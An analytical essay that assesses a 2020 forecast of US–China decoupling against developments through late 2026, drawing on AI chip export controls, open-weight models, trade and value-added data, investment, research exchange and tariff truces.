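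That changed in 2025. In October, Huang said that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. He was lobbying for looser controls at the time and had a reason to make the loss sound total, but the share clearly fell. The $2.4 billion of autumn 2026 was about 2% of Nvidia's revenue that quarter, which Xinhua put at $115.8 billion.

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main replacement, and estimates of how many it makes differ by a factor of four. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated about 800,000. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its leading model, the 910C, in 2026, about twice as many as in 2025.

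Part of the disagreement is probably about what to count. TSMC unknowingly made more than two million Ascend processor dies (the pieces of silicon inside a finished chip) for Huawei before October 2024, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Huawei could keep drawing on that stock, using two dies for each 910C. Counts of shipments include those dies, but counts of what Chinese factories can produce don't. Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory, which Washington stopped foreign suppliers from selling to China in December 2024.

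The lower estimate of Huawei's capacity in 2025 was not much larger than the middle estimate of the chips smuggled into China during 2024. All the estimates of Huawei's capacity were small compared with Nvidia's. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calculated in December 2025 that Huawei's chips for that year had about 5% of the total computing power of Nvidia's, and that the figure would fall to 2% by 2027.

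James nonetheless judged in August 2026 that the H200 had arrived too late, because Chinese-made chips already dominated the market. Huawei and its domestic rivals have taken the customers that Nvidia lost, but those customers have fewer and slower chips than they would buy if they could. Designing out had barely begun in 2020. By late 2026 it had happened in China's AI chip market, though smuggling suggests that many buyers did not choose it.

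### Did China's response surprise markets?

Bremmer and Kupchan based their prediction of a surprise partly on China's new $29 billion national semiconductor fund, the second of three. The first raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, the second raised 204.2 billion in 2019, and the third raised 344 billion, or about $47.5 billion, in May 2024.

The second fund was 47% larger than the first. The same growth again would have produced a third fund of about 300 billion yuan, and the actual fund was 14% larger than that. By this measure, Chinese support grew a great deal, but only slightly more than the trend implied. The measure leaves out tax breaks, local subsidies and cheap loans, as well as Beijing's pressure on companies not to buy from Nvidia. That pressure may have helped Chinese chipmakers more than another fund would have, because it gave them customers.

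Share prices are a rough test of what investors expected. Nvidia's shares fell by 17% on 27 January 2025, erasing $589 billion of market value, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. They fell by about 7% on 16 April 2025, after Nvidia disclosed the H20 licence requirement. Investors reacted more to a Chinese advance than to an American export control, as the forecast would suggest.

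But investors feared that AI developers everywhere would need fewer chips, which was not what Bremmer and Kupchan had described. A hedge fund, not the state, had financed DeepSeek, and DeepSeek had trained its model on Nvidia chips. Nvidia's shares recovered within months. The episode supports the general idea that markets underrated Chinese technology, but gives little support to the forecast's mechanism. Nothing comparable happened in 2020, so the prediction was wrong for that year but partly right over the longer horizon.

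### Equipment, cloud and talent

Within the chip supply chain, China depends most on other countries for the machines that make chips. Washington could not restrict sales of these machines alone, because Dutch and Japanese companies make many of them. Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. In September 2023 the Netherlands did the same for the more advanced of ASML's immersion lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch government had kept ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China since 2019.

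Chinese chipmakers responded by buying more of the foreign equipment they could still get. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023 and 41% in 2024. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), US senators have proposed compelling the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions, which implies that gaps remain. Beijing is also pushing chipmakers to replace foreign equipment. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Beijing was requiring them to use Chinese equipment for at least half of any new capacity. The US and China have separated in the most advanced chip technology but remain closely tied in less advanced technology.

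Cloud computing, which the forecast named as a strategic sector, developed in a way that Bremmer and Kupchan did not describe. The separation inside China predates 2020, since Amazon and Microsoft could offer cloud services there only through Chinese partners. Outside China, the cloud became a way around the chip controls. CSET pointed out after the 2023 revision that Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips from American and other foreign providers, although their subsidiaries abroad could no longer freely buy them. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Tim Scott, the committee's chair, citing reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

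A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million points of total performance. On the scoring used above, that is about 2,400 A100s or 760 H200s. Data centres already over the limit have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts many American-owned buyers.

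The timing also bears on claim E. ABC News reported that Trump suggested the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips, to avoid a "blow up" with China. A diplomatic truce can evidently slow the controls. But the rule still came out, on the day Trump left for a trip that was to include a meeting with Xi. Morrison Foerster describes the trend since 2022 as expansion "in fits and starts".

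The United States and China still share much of their AI talent. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked leading AI researchers through a major 2022 conference, found that 38% of those at US institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment found that of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. China depends less on this exchange than it did. A Hoover Institution study of DeepSeek's researchers found that more than half had never studied or worked abroad.

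### Models

The forecast is hard to judge for AI models, because companies in each country build on the other's work while both governments try to limit the exchange. On 4 November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the parameters needed to run it. A month later it ranked highest among open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). An American company can download such a model and run it on its own servers without sending data to China.

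Some American companies use Chinese AI models. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that its customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models. OpenRouter, an American service that connects developers to hundreds of models, found in a study published in December 2025 that Chinese open-weight models had handled about 13% of its traffic over the previous year, and nearly 30% in some weeks. OpenRouter serves developers in many countries, so these figures are only a loose guide to what American companies use.

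American developers have tried to limit Chinese access to their models. OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, and Anthropic extended its ban to Chinese-owned companies abroad in September 2025. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quoted a US official who considered distillation the main reason for how far Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, American companies that adopt Chinese models are relying partly on work done by American developers.

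On 16 October 2026, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which concern models, AI agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source releases, so models like Kimi could probably keep circulating. In November, by contrast, a US rule formally removed a licence requirement for certain model weights. The Biden administration had introduced the requirement in January 2025, and the Trump administration had declined to enforce it.

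Claim A therefore fails for models by late 2026. Bremmer and Kupchan predicted rival software that would compete with American products, not software that American companies would build on, though a generous grader might still count open-weight models. Their account of semiconductors applies quite well to AI chips, because they expected tougher US controls and a large Chinese effort to replace American parts. For models, the firm's 2018 forecast of a race to master AI was the better guide, although it also expected the two countries' technologies to grow apart.

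## Trade, investment and research

Bremmer and Kupchan wrote that the split had already begun in strategic technologies such as phones, chips and AI models. Their core forecast was that it would spread during 2020 to ordinary trade, investment, media and academic research.

### What happened in 2020

Goods trade did not follow the forecast that year. US imports from China fell slightly, but imports from other countries fell further, so China's share rose by about half a percentage point. US exports to China grew by 17%. The table uses Census Bureau figures in billions of dollars. The later rows come from the *December and Annual 2022* (2023) and *December and Annual 2025* (2026) editions of the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services*.

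| Year | Imports from China | Exports to China | Total | China's share of US goods imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 451 | 106 | 557 | 18% |
| 2020 | 435 | 125 | 560 | 19% |
| 2022 | 537 | 154 | 691 | 16% |
| 2024 | 439 | 143 | 582 | 13% |
| 2025 | 308 | 106 | 415 | 9% |

The pandemic cut Chinese shipments early in 2020 by closing factories, then raised them later in the year as Americans stuck at home bought Chinese laptops and masks. Trade after the emergency is a better test of the forecast. In 2022, trade between the United States and China reached a record, although inflation accounts for some of the rise.

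China missed its purchase targets under the Phase One trade deal, but this is weak evidence of decoupling because US goods exports to China rose in both 2020 and 2021. China had promised to buy $502.4 billion of US goods and services over those two years, $200 billion more than 2017 levels implied. It bought $288.8 billion, or 57%, according to The Wire China (2022). In 2020 it met 82% of its target for farm goods, 57% for manufactured goods and 37% for energy, according to the US-China Business Council (2021). Chad Bown, a trade economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, said the pandemic was only partly to blame, the South China Morning Post reported. In WITA's *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*, he wrote that the targets were unrealistic and that the trade war had already pushed US exports $13.6 billion below their 2017 level.

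The investment evidence for decoupling in 2020 was mixed. Rhodium Group, a research firm that tracks Chinese investment, found that US direct investment in China, such as new factories and takeovers, fell by about a third that year, to $8.7 billion. The United Nations recorded a 35% fall in direct investment worldwide, so the pandemic could explain the whole drop. Chinese direct investment in the United States rose slightly to $7.2 billion, after collapsing from $46 billion in 2016 before the forecast was made. Financial ties grew. Beijing lifted its limits on foreign ownership of fund managers and brokerages in April 2020, and Chinese companies raised about $12 billion by listing shares in the United States, more than three times the 2019 total.

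Government decisions fit claim B much better. In March, after Washington capped staff at Chinese state media in the United States, China expelled journalists from three American newspapers. In May President Trump barred Chinese graduate students with links to institutions that supported China's military, and by September the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas. Trump ordered bans on the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat in August, though courts blocked them. In November he forbade Americans to buy shares in companies that the Pentagon linked to the Chinese military, and in December he signed a law to remove Chinese companies from US stock markets if they withheld audit records.

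None of these measures had a public health purpose, and Bremmer and Kupchan's chart had included action against Chinese students and scrutiny of listed companies. For 2020, claim B was therefore right about restrictions on investment, media and research, but wrong about the flow of goods and money.

### Two ways to count Chinese imports

China's direct share of US imports, which counts only goods shipped from China itself, fell from 21% in 2017 to 8% in the last quarter of 2025, roughly where it had been when China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Share of U.S. Imports Has Plunged* (2026) reports these figures, which update Alfaro and Chor's *An Anatomy of the Great Reallocation in US Supply Chain Trade* (2025). Alfaro and Chor tracked US imports in more than 5,300 product categories and compared them with tariff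 rates. Total US imports kept growing, so they concluded that the United States had decoupled from China but not from the world.

NBER's *Reallocation of Global Supply Chains* (2026) also found that tariffs explain part of the fall in China's share of US imports. An extra tariff of 20 percentage points on a product cut China's share of imports of that product by about 5 points. US companies first moved orders for goods they could easily buy elsewhere. By 2021–2024 they were also moving orders for specialised goods whose suppliers are hard to replace. This supports claim E, because a company that has paid to rebuild a supply chain has little reason to pay again to move it back.

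*Made with China* (Lovely and Wan, 2026) used a different method and found a much smaller change. Customs data record a product's country of origin. As the Cato Institute explains, US law generally treats goods made in Vietnam as Vietnamese, even when they contain Chinese parts.

A hypothetical phone costs an American importer $400, made up of $150 for Chinese parts, $200 for Korean parts and $50 for assembly. If a factory in China assembles it, customs data show $400 of imports from China, although only $200 of the value is Chinese. If the factory moves to Vietnam and keeps the same suppliers, customs data show no imports from China, but $150 of the value is still Chinese. China's direct share falls from 100% to zero, while its value-added share, the part of the value created in China, falls from 50% to 37.5%.

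Lovely and Wan traced Chinese value through the whole US import basket, using Asian Development Bank tables that estimate what each industry in each country buys from every other. The standard calculation with such tables is:

Chinese value added in US imports = v(I − A)⁻¹m

Here m is a list of US imports by country and industry, and A is a table of the inputs each industry needs to produce a dollar of output. The list v gives the value each Chinese industry adds per dollar of output, with zeros for other countries, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The middle term equals I + A + A² + ..., so it counts the factory that made the product, its suppliers, their suppliers, and so on.

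By this method, China's share of the value in US imports fell by only 2 percentage points from 2017 to 2024, while its direct share fell by 7, according to the Peterson Institute for International Economics (2026). China Daily's *Tariffs largely failed to curb reliance on China* (2026) misreported the 2-point fall as a 2% drop in Chinese exports reaching the United States, and said direct exports had fallen by 60%. Direct imports from China actually fell by about 40% from 2017 to 2025. The newspaper's figure probably came from China's share of US imports, which fell by about 60%, from 22% to 9%.

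The two teams mostly agree on the facts but disagree about what counts as decoupling. The Stanford summary of Alfaro and Chor's work also reports a small fall in China's value-added share, from 15.7% in 2017 to 15.3% in 2022. In an online discussion that China Daily reported, Lovely said that "this decoupling is not happening" and estimated that about a quarter of what Americans consume from China arrives through other countries.

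That conclusion is too strong for late 2026, because Lovely and Wan's data stop in 2024. Direct imports from China fell by another 30% in 2025, after the largest tariff increases. The tables are also estimates, generally based on the assumption that a Vietnamese industry uses the same mix of inputs for its American customers as for everyone else. If American buyers insist on fewer Chinese parts, the method overstates China's share.

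There is still reason to expect Chinese value added to fall less than direct imports. Bown (2026), in *How did Trump’s 2025 trade war affect the decoupling*, found that US imports of smartphones, laptops, monitors and game consoles held up in 2025 because companies quickly switched to existing suppliers in India and Vietnam. Much of this switch resembles the move in the invented phone example. Clothing and footwear importers mostly kept their supply chains, perhaps because tariffs on other countries had risen nearly as much. As of late 2026, claim B has come true for direct trade. It had barely begun to come true for value added by 2024, and the effect of 2025 is unknown.

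### How the AI boom changed the figures

Bown also found that much of the long-term shift in US imports toward Taiwan and Mexico came from demand for AI data centres rather than from supply chains leaving China. A study by Michael Waugh, an economist at the Federal Reserve, supports this. US trade in AI-related products was 73% higher in January 2026 than in 2023, according to Conversable Economist (2026), and Taiwan and Mexico accounted for about half of this trade in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). In December 2025, the United States imported more from Taiwan than from China for the first time in decades, according to Bloomberg Law (2026).

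A surge in imports from Taiwan lowers China's share of US imports even if Chinese sales stay the same. The $308 billion of goods imported from China in 2025 made up 9% of that year's US goods imports, but would have been 13% of the 2017 total of about $2.34 trillion. By this rough calculation, about two thirds of the fall in China's share since 2017 comes from lower Chinese sales and one third from growth in imports from elsewhere, only some of it related to AI.

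Even the AI part may include some decoupling. China's share of US data-centre equipment imports fell from 41% in 2020 to 11% in 2025, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*. The coalition lobbies for tariffs, but if its figures are right, China would probably have won more AI orders had relations been better.

The part of claim D about supply chains becoming regional has so far been mostly wrong. Vietnam, Taiwan and Mexico each gained between 3 and 5 percentage points of the US import market from 2017 to 2025, according to NBER, but Canada lost 1 or 2. North America therefore gained little overall, and most of the replacement goods still crossed the Pacific. Huang and Smith argued in June 2020 that American dependence on Asian manufacturing was "remarkably stable over time", which was a better guide than the forecast. Alfaro and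 Chor did see early signs in 2025 of a move toward suppliers with closer production networks.

### Investment and research since 2020

US venture capital investment in China fell sharply after a boom, from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to the data company PitchBook. The White House did not announce limits on outbound investment until August 2023, so the rules cannot have caused the fall directly. Beijing's campaign against its own internet companies and China's slower growth probably contributed more.

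The US rules, which took effect in January 2025, ban some American investments in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum computing and AI, and require investors to report others. In December 2025 Congress wrote the restrictions into law, extended them to supercomputing and hypersonic weapons, and gave the Treasury 450 days to issue new regulations. Because the rules cover only strategic technologies, they deepen the original split but don't extend it to ordinary business.

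Other investment has changed less, or changed earlier. US direct investment in China was worth just over $120 billion in 2024, slightly more than in 2019. Chinese direct investment in the United States was below $5 billion in 2022, by Rhodium's count, but most of the decline came before the forecast. China's reported holdings of US government debt fell from nearly $1.1 trillion at the start of 2020 to less than $700 billion in late 2025, though Beijing may hold more through accounts in other countries. ByteDance transferred control of TikTok's US business to a joint venture in January 2026 and kept a stake of just under 20%. In May 2026 the two governments set up a board to identify areas for Chinese investment in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Tariff Actions Since 2018* (2026).

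University enrolment is better evidence of a lasting change. The Institute of International Education counted 372,532 Chinese students in the United States in 2019–20 and 317,299 a year later. The pandemic explains that fall, since total foreign enrolment dropped by a similar proportion. But by 2024–25 total foreign enrolment had reached a record of nearly 1.2 million, while Chinese enrolment had fallen further, to 265,919. The number of Americans studying in China fell from more than 11,000 in 2018–19 to fewer than 1,000 in early 2024, by the US ambassador's estimate.

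Joint research has also declined. *Nature* reported in 2022 that the number of papers with authors in both the United States and China had fallen in 2021, and that the number of researchers declaring affiliations in both had fallen by more than 20% in three years. The two governments renewed their science agreement in December 2024 but limited it to basic research. On research, claim B was right about policy in 2020, and by late 2026 it was also right about actual exchange. On investment, it was only partly right by late 2026, because the largest fall in direct investment came too early and many of the new rules cover technologies that were already in dispute.

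### Tariffs, rare earths and the truce

Claim D's other half, that both governments would use trade as a weapon, was already true in 2020. That year China restricted Australian barley and wine after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of the coronavirus. The confrontation of 2025 was much larger. The Congressional Research Service gives these approximate average tariffs:

| Date | US tariff on Chinese goods | Chinese tariff on US goods |
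|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.7% | 8% |
| 2019 | 19% | 21% |
| April 2025 (peak) | 164% | 146% |
| May 2025 | 49% | 31% |
| November 2025 | 39% | 31% |
| July 2026 | 36.5% | 31% |

China buys far less from the United States than it sells there, so it has fewer imports to tax. It turned to restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, weapons and electronics. In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven of them, and Ford temporarily closed a plant because it could not get enough magnets. In October China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export some products containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value. The requirement closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule.

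Trump threatened another 100% tariff, then met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce. Washington lowered its tariffs, and Beijing suspended the October rules for a year but kept the April licences. By then the two governments were also bargaining over chip sales. In September 2026 they extended the truce to 10 January 2027, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was keeping its promise to buy soybeans but falling short on other farm goods.

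After the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers, he replaced them in February 2026 with a temporary 10% tariff. When that expired in July, his administration imposed a 12.5% tariff under Section 301, citing China's failure to ban imports made with forced labour. The trade-weighted average US tariff on Chinese goods rose to 27.2% in July, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). But USAFacts' *What is the average US tariff rate* reports that the duties importers actually paid in August came to 22.8% of the value of Chinese goods.

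On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed new tariffs on 14 economies. Most Chinese goods would face tariffs totalling up to 20%, including the forced-labour tariff, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). None of the new tariffs is in effect, and requests to speak at hearings are due by 5 January 2027. Beijing has said it will adjust its own tariffs in response to American measures, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of 24% additional tariff on US imports* (2026).

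These events mostly support claim E. The extreme tariffs of April 2025 lasted about a month, but tariffs have stayed well above their 2019 level after each cut, and the administration quickly replaced those it lost in court. There are also signs of movement the other way. China Daily cites a Reuters finding that some American buyers were returning to Chinese suppliers, though no hard data show how many. The November proposal sets a tariff ceiling of 35% for Vietnam, or 20% if it signs a trade agreement, which could weaken the incentive to leave China. The US goods deficit with China fell to $91.2 billion in January–July 2026, from $128.8 billion a year earlier, but the July deficit was about the same in both years, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America (2026).

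### How Eurasia Group changed its view

Eurasia Group's *The Top Risks of 2025* (2025) listed as its third risk a US–China breakdown that would bring an "unmanaged decoupling". GZERO Media later called this the least accurate prediction in the report. The reviewer argued that China's mineral controls had made Trump recognise the danger to the United States, and that both governments had then managed their tensions better. Another GZERO Media review (2025) judged that relations had broken down sharply, but "far more briefly than expected".

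Both reviews assessed relations between the governments. US imports from China fell more steeply in 2025 than in any other year since the trade war began. The firm's mistake was therefore to expect unmanaged conflict, and the reviews do not show that it was wrong to expect decoupling.

In January Eurasia Group (2026) listed deglobalisation as a red herring, while acknowledging that trade had stagnated as a share of the world economy and that US tariffs were at levels last seen in the 1930s. That judgement is hard to reconcile with Bremmer and Kupchan's view in 2020 that decoupling was hugely important for globalisation. It is consistent with their forecast about the United States and China, because trade between the two can shrink while world trade holds steady.

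US–China goods trade was only about 2.4% of world goods trade in 2024. It fell by $167 billion in 2025, about 0.7% of the world total, and other trade replaced much of the loss. US imports from Vietnam and Taiwan rose by $142 billion that year, more than the $130 billion fall in imports from China. China also sold more to other countries, and its total exports grew.

Decoupling can even increase world trade as customs offices measure it. When the invented phone is assembled in China, $200 of Korean parts and the finished $400 phone cross borders, for a total of $600. If assembly moves to Vietnam, the $150 of Chinese parts crosses a border too, and the total rises to $750 for the same phone.
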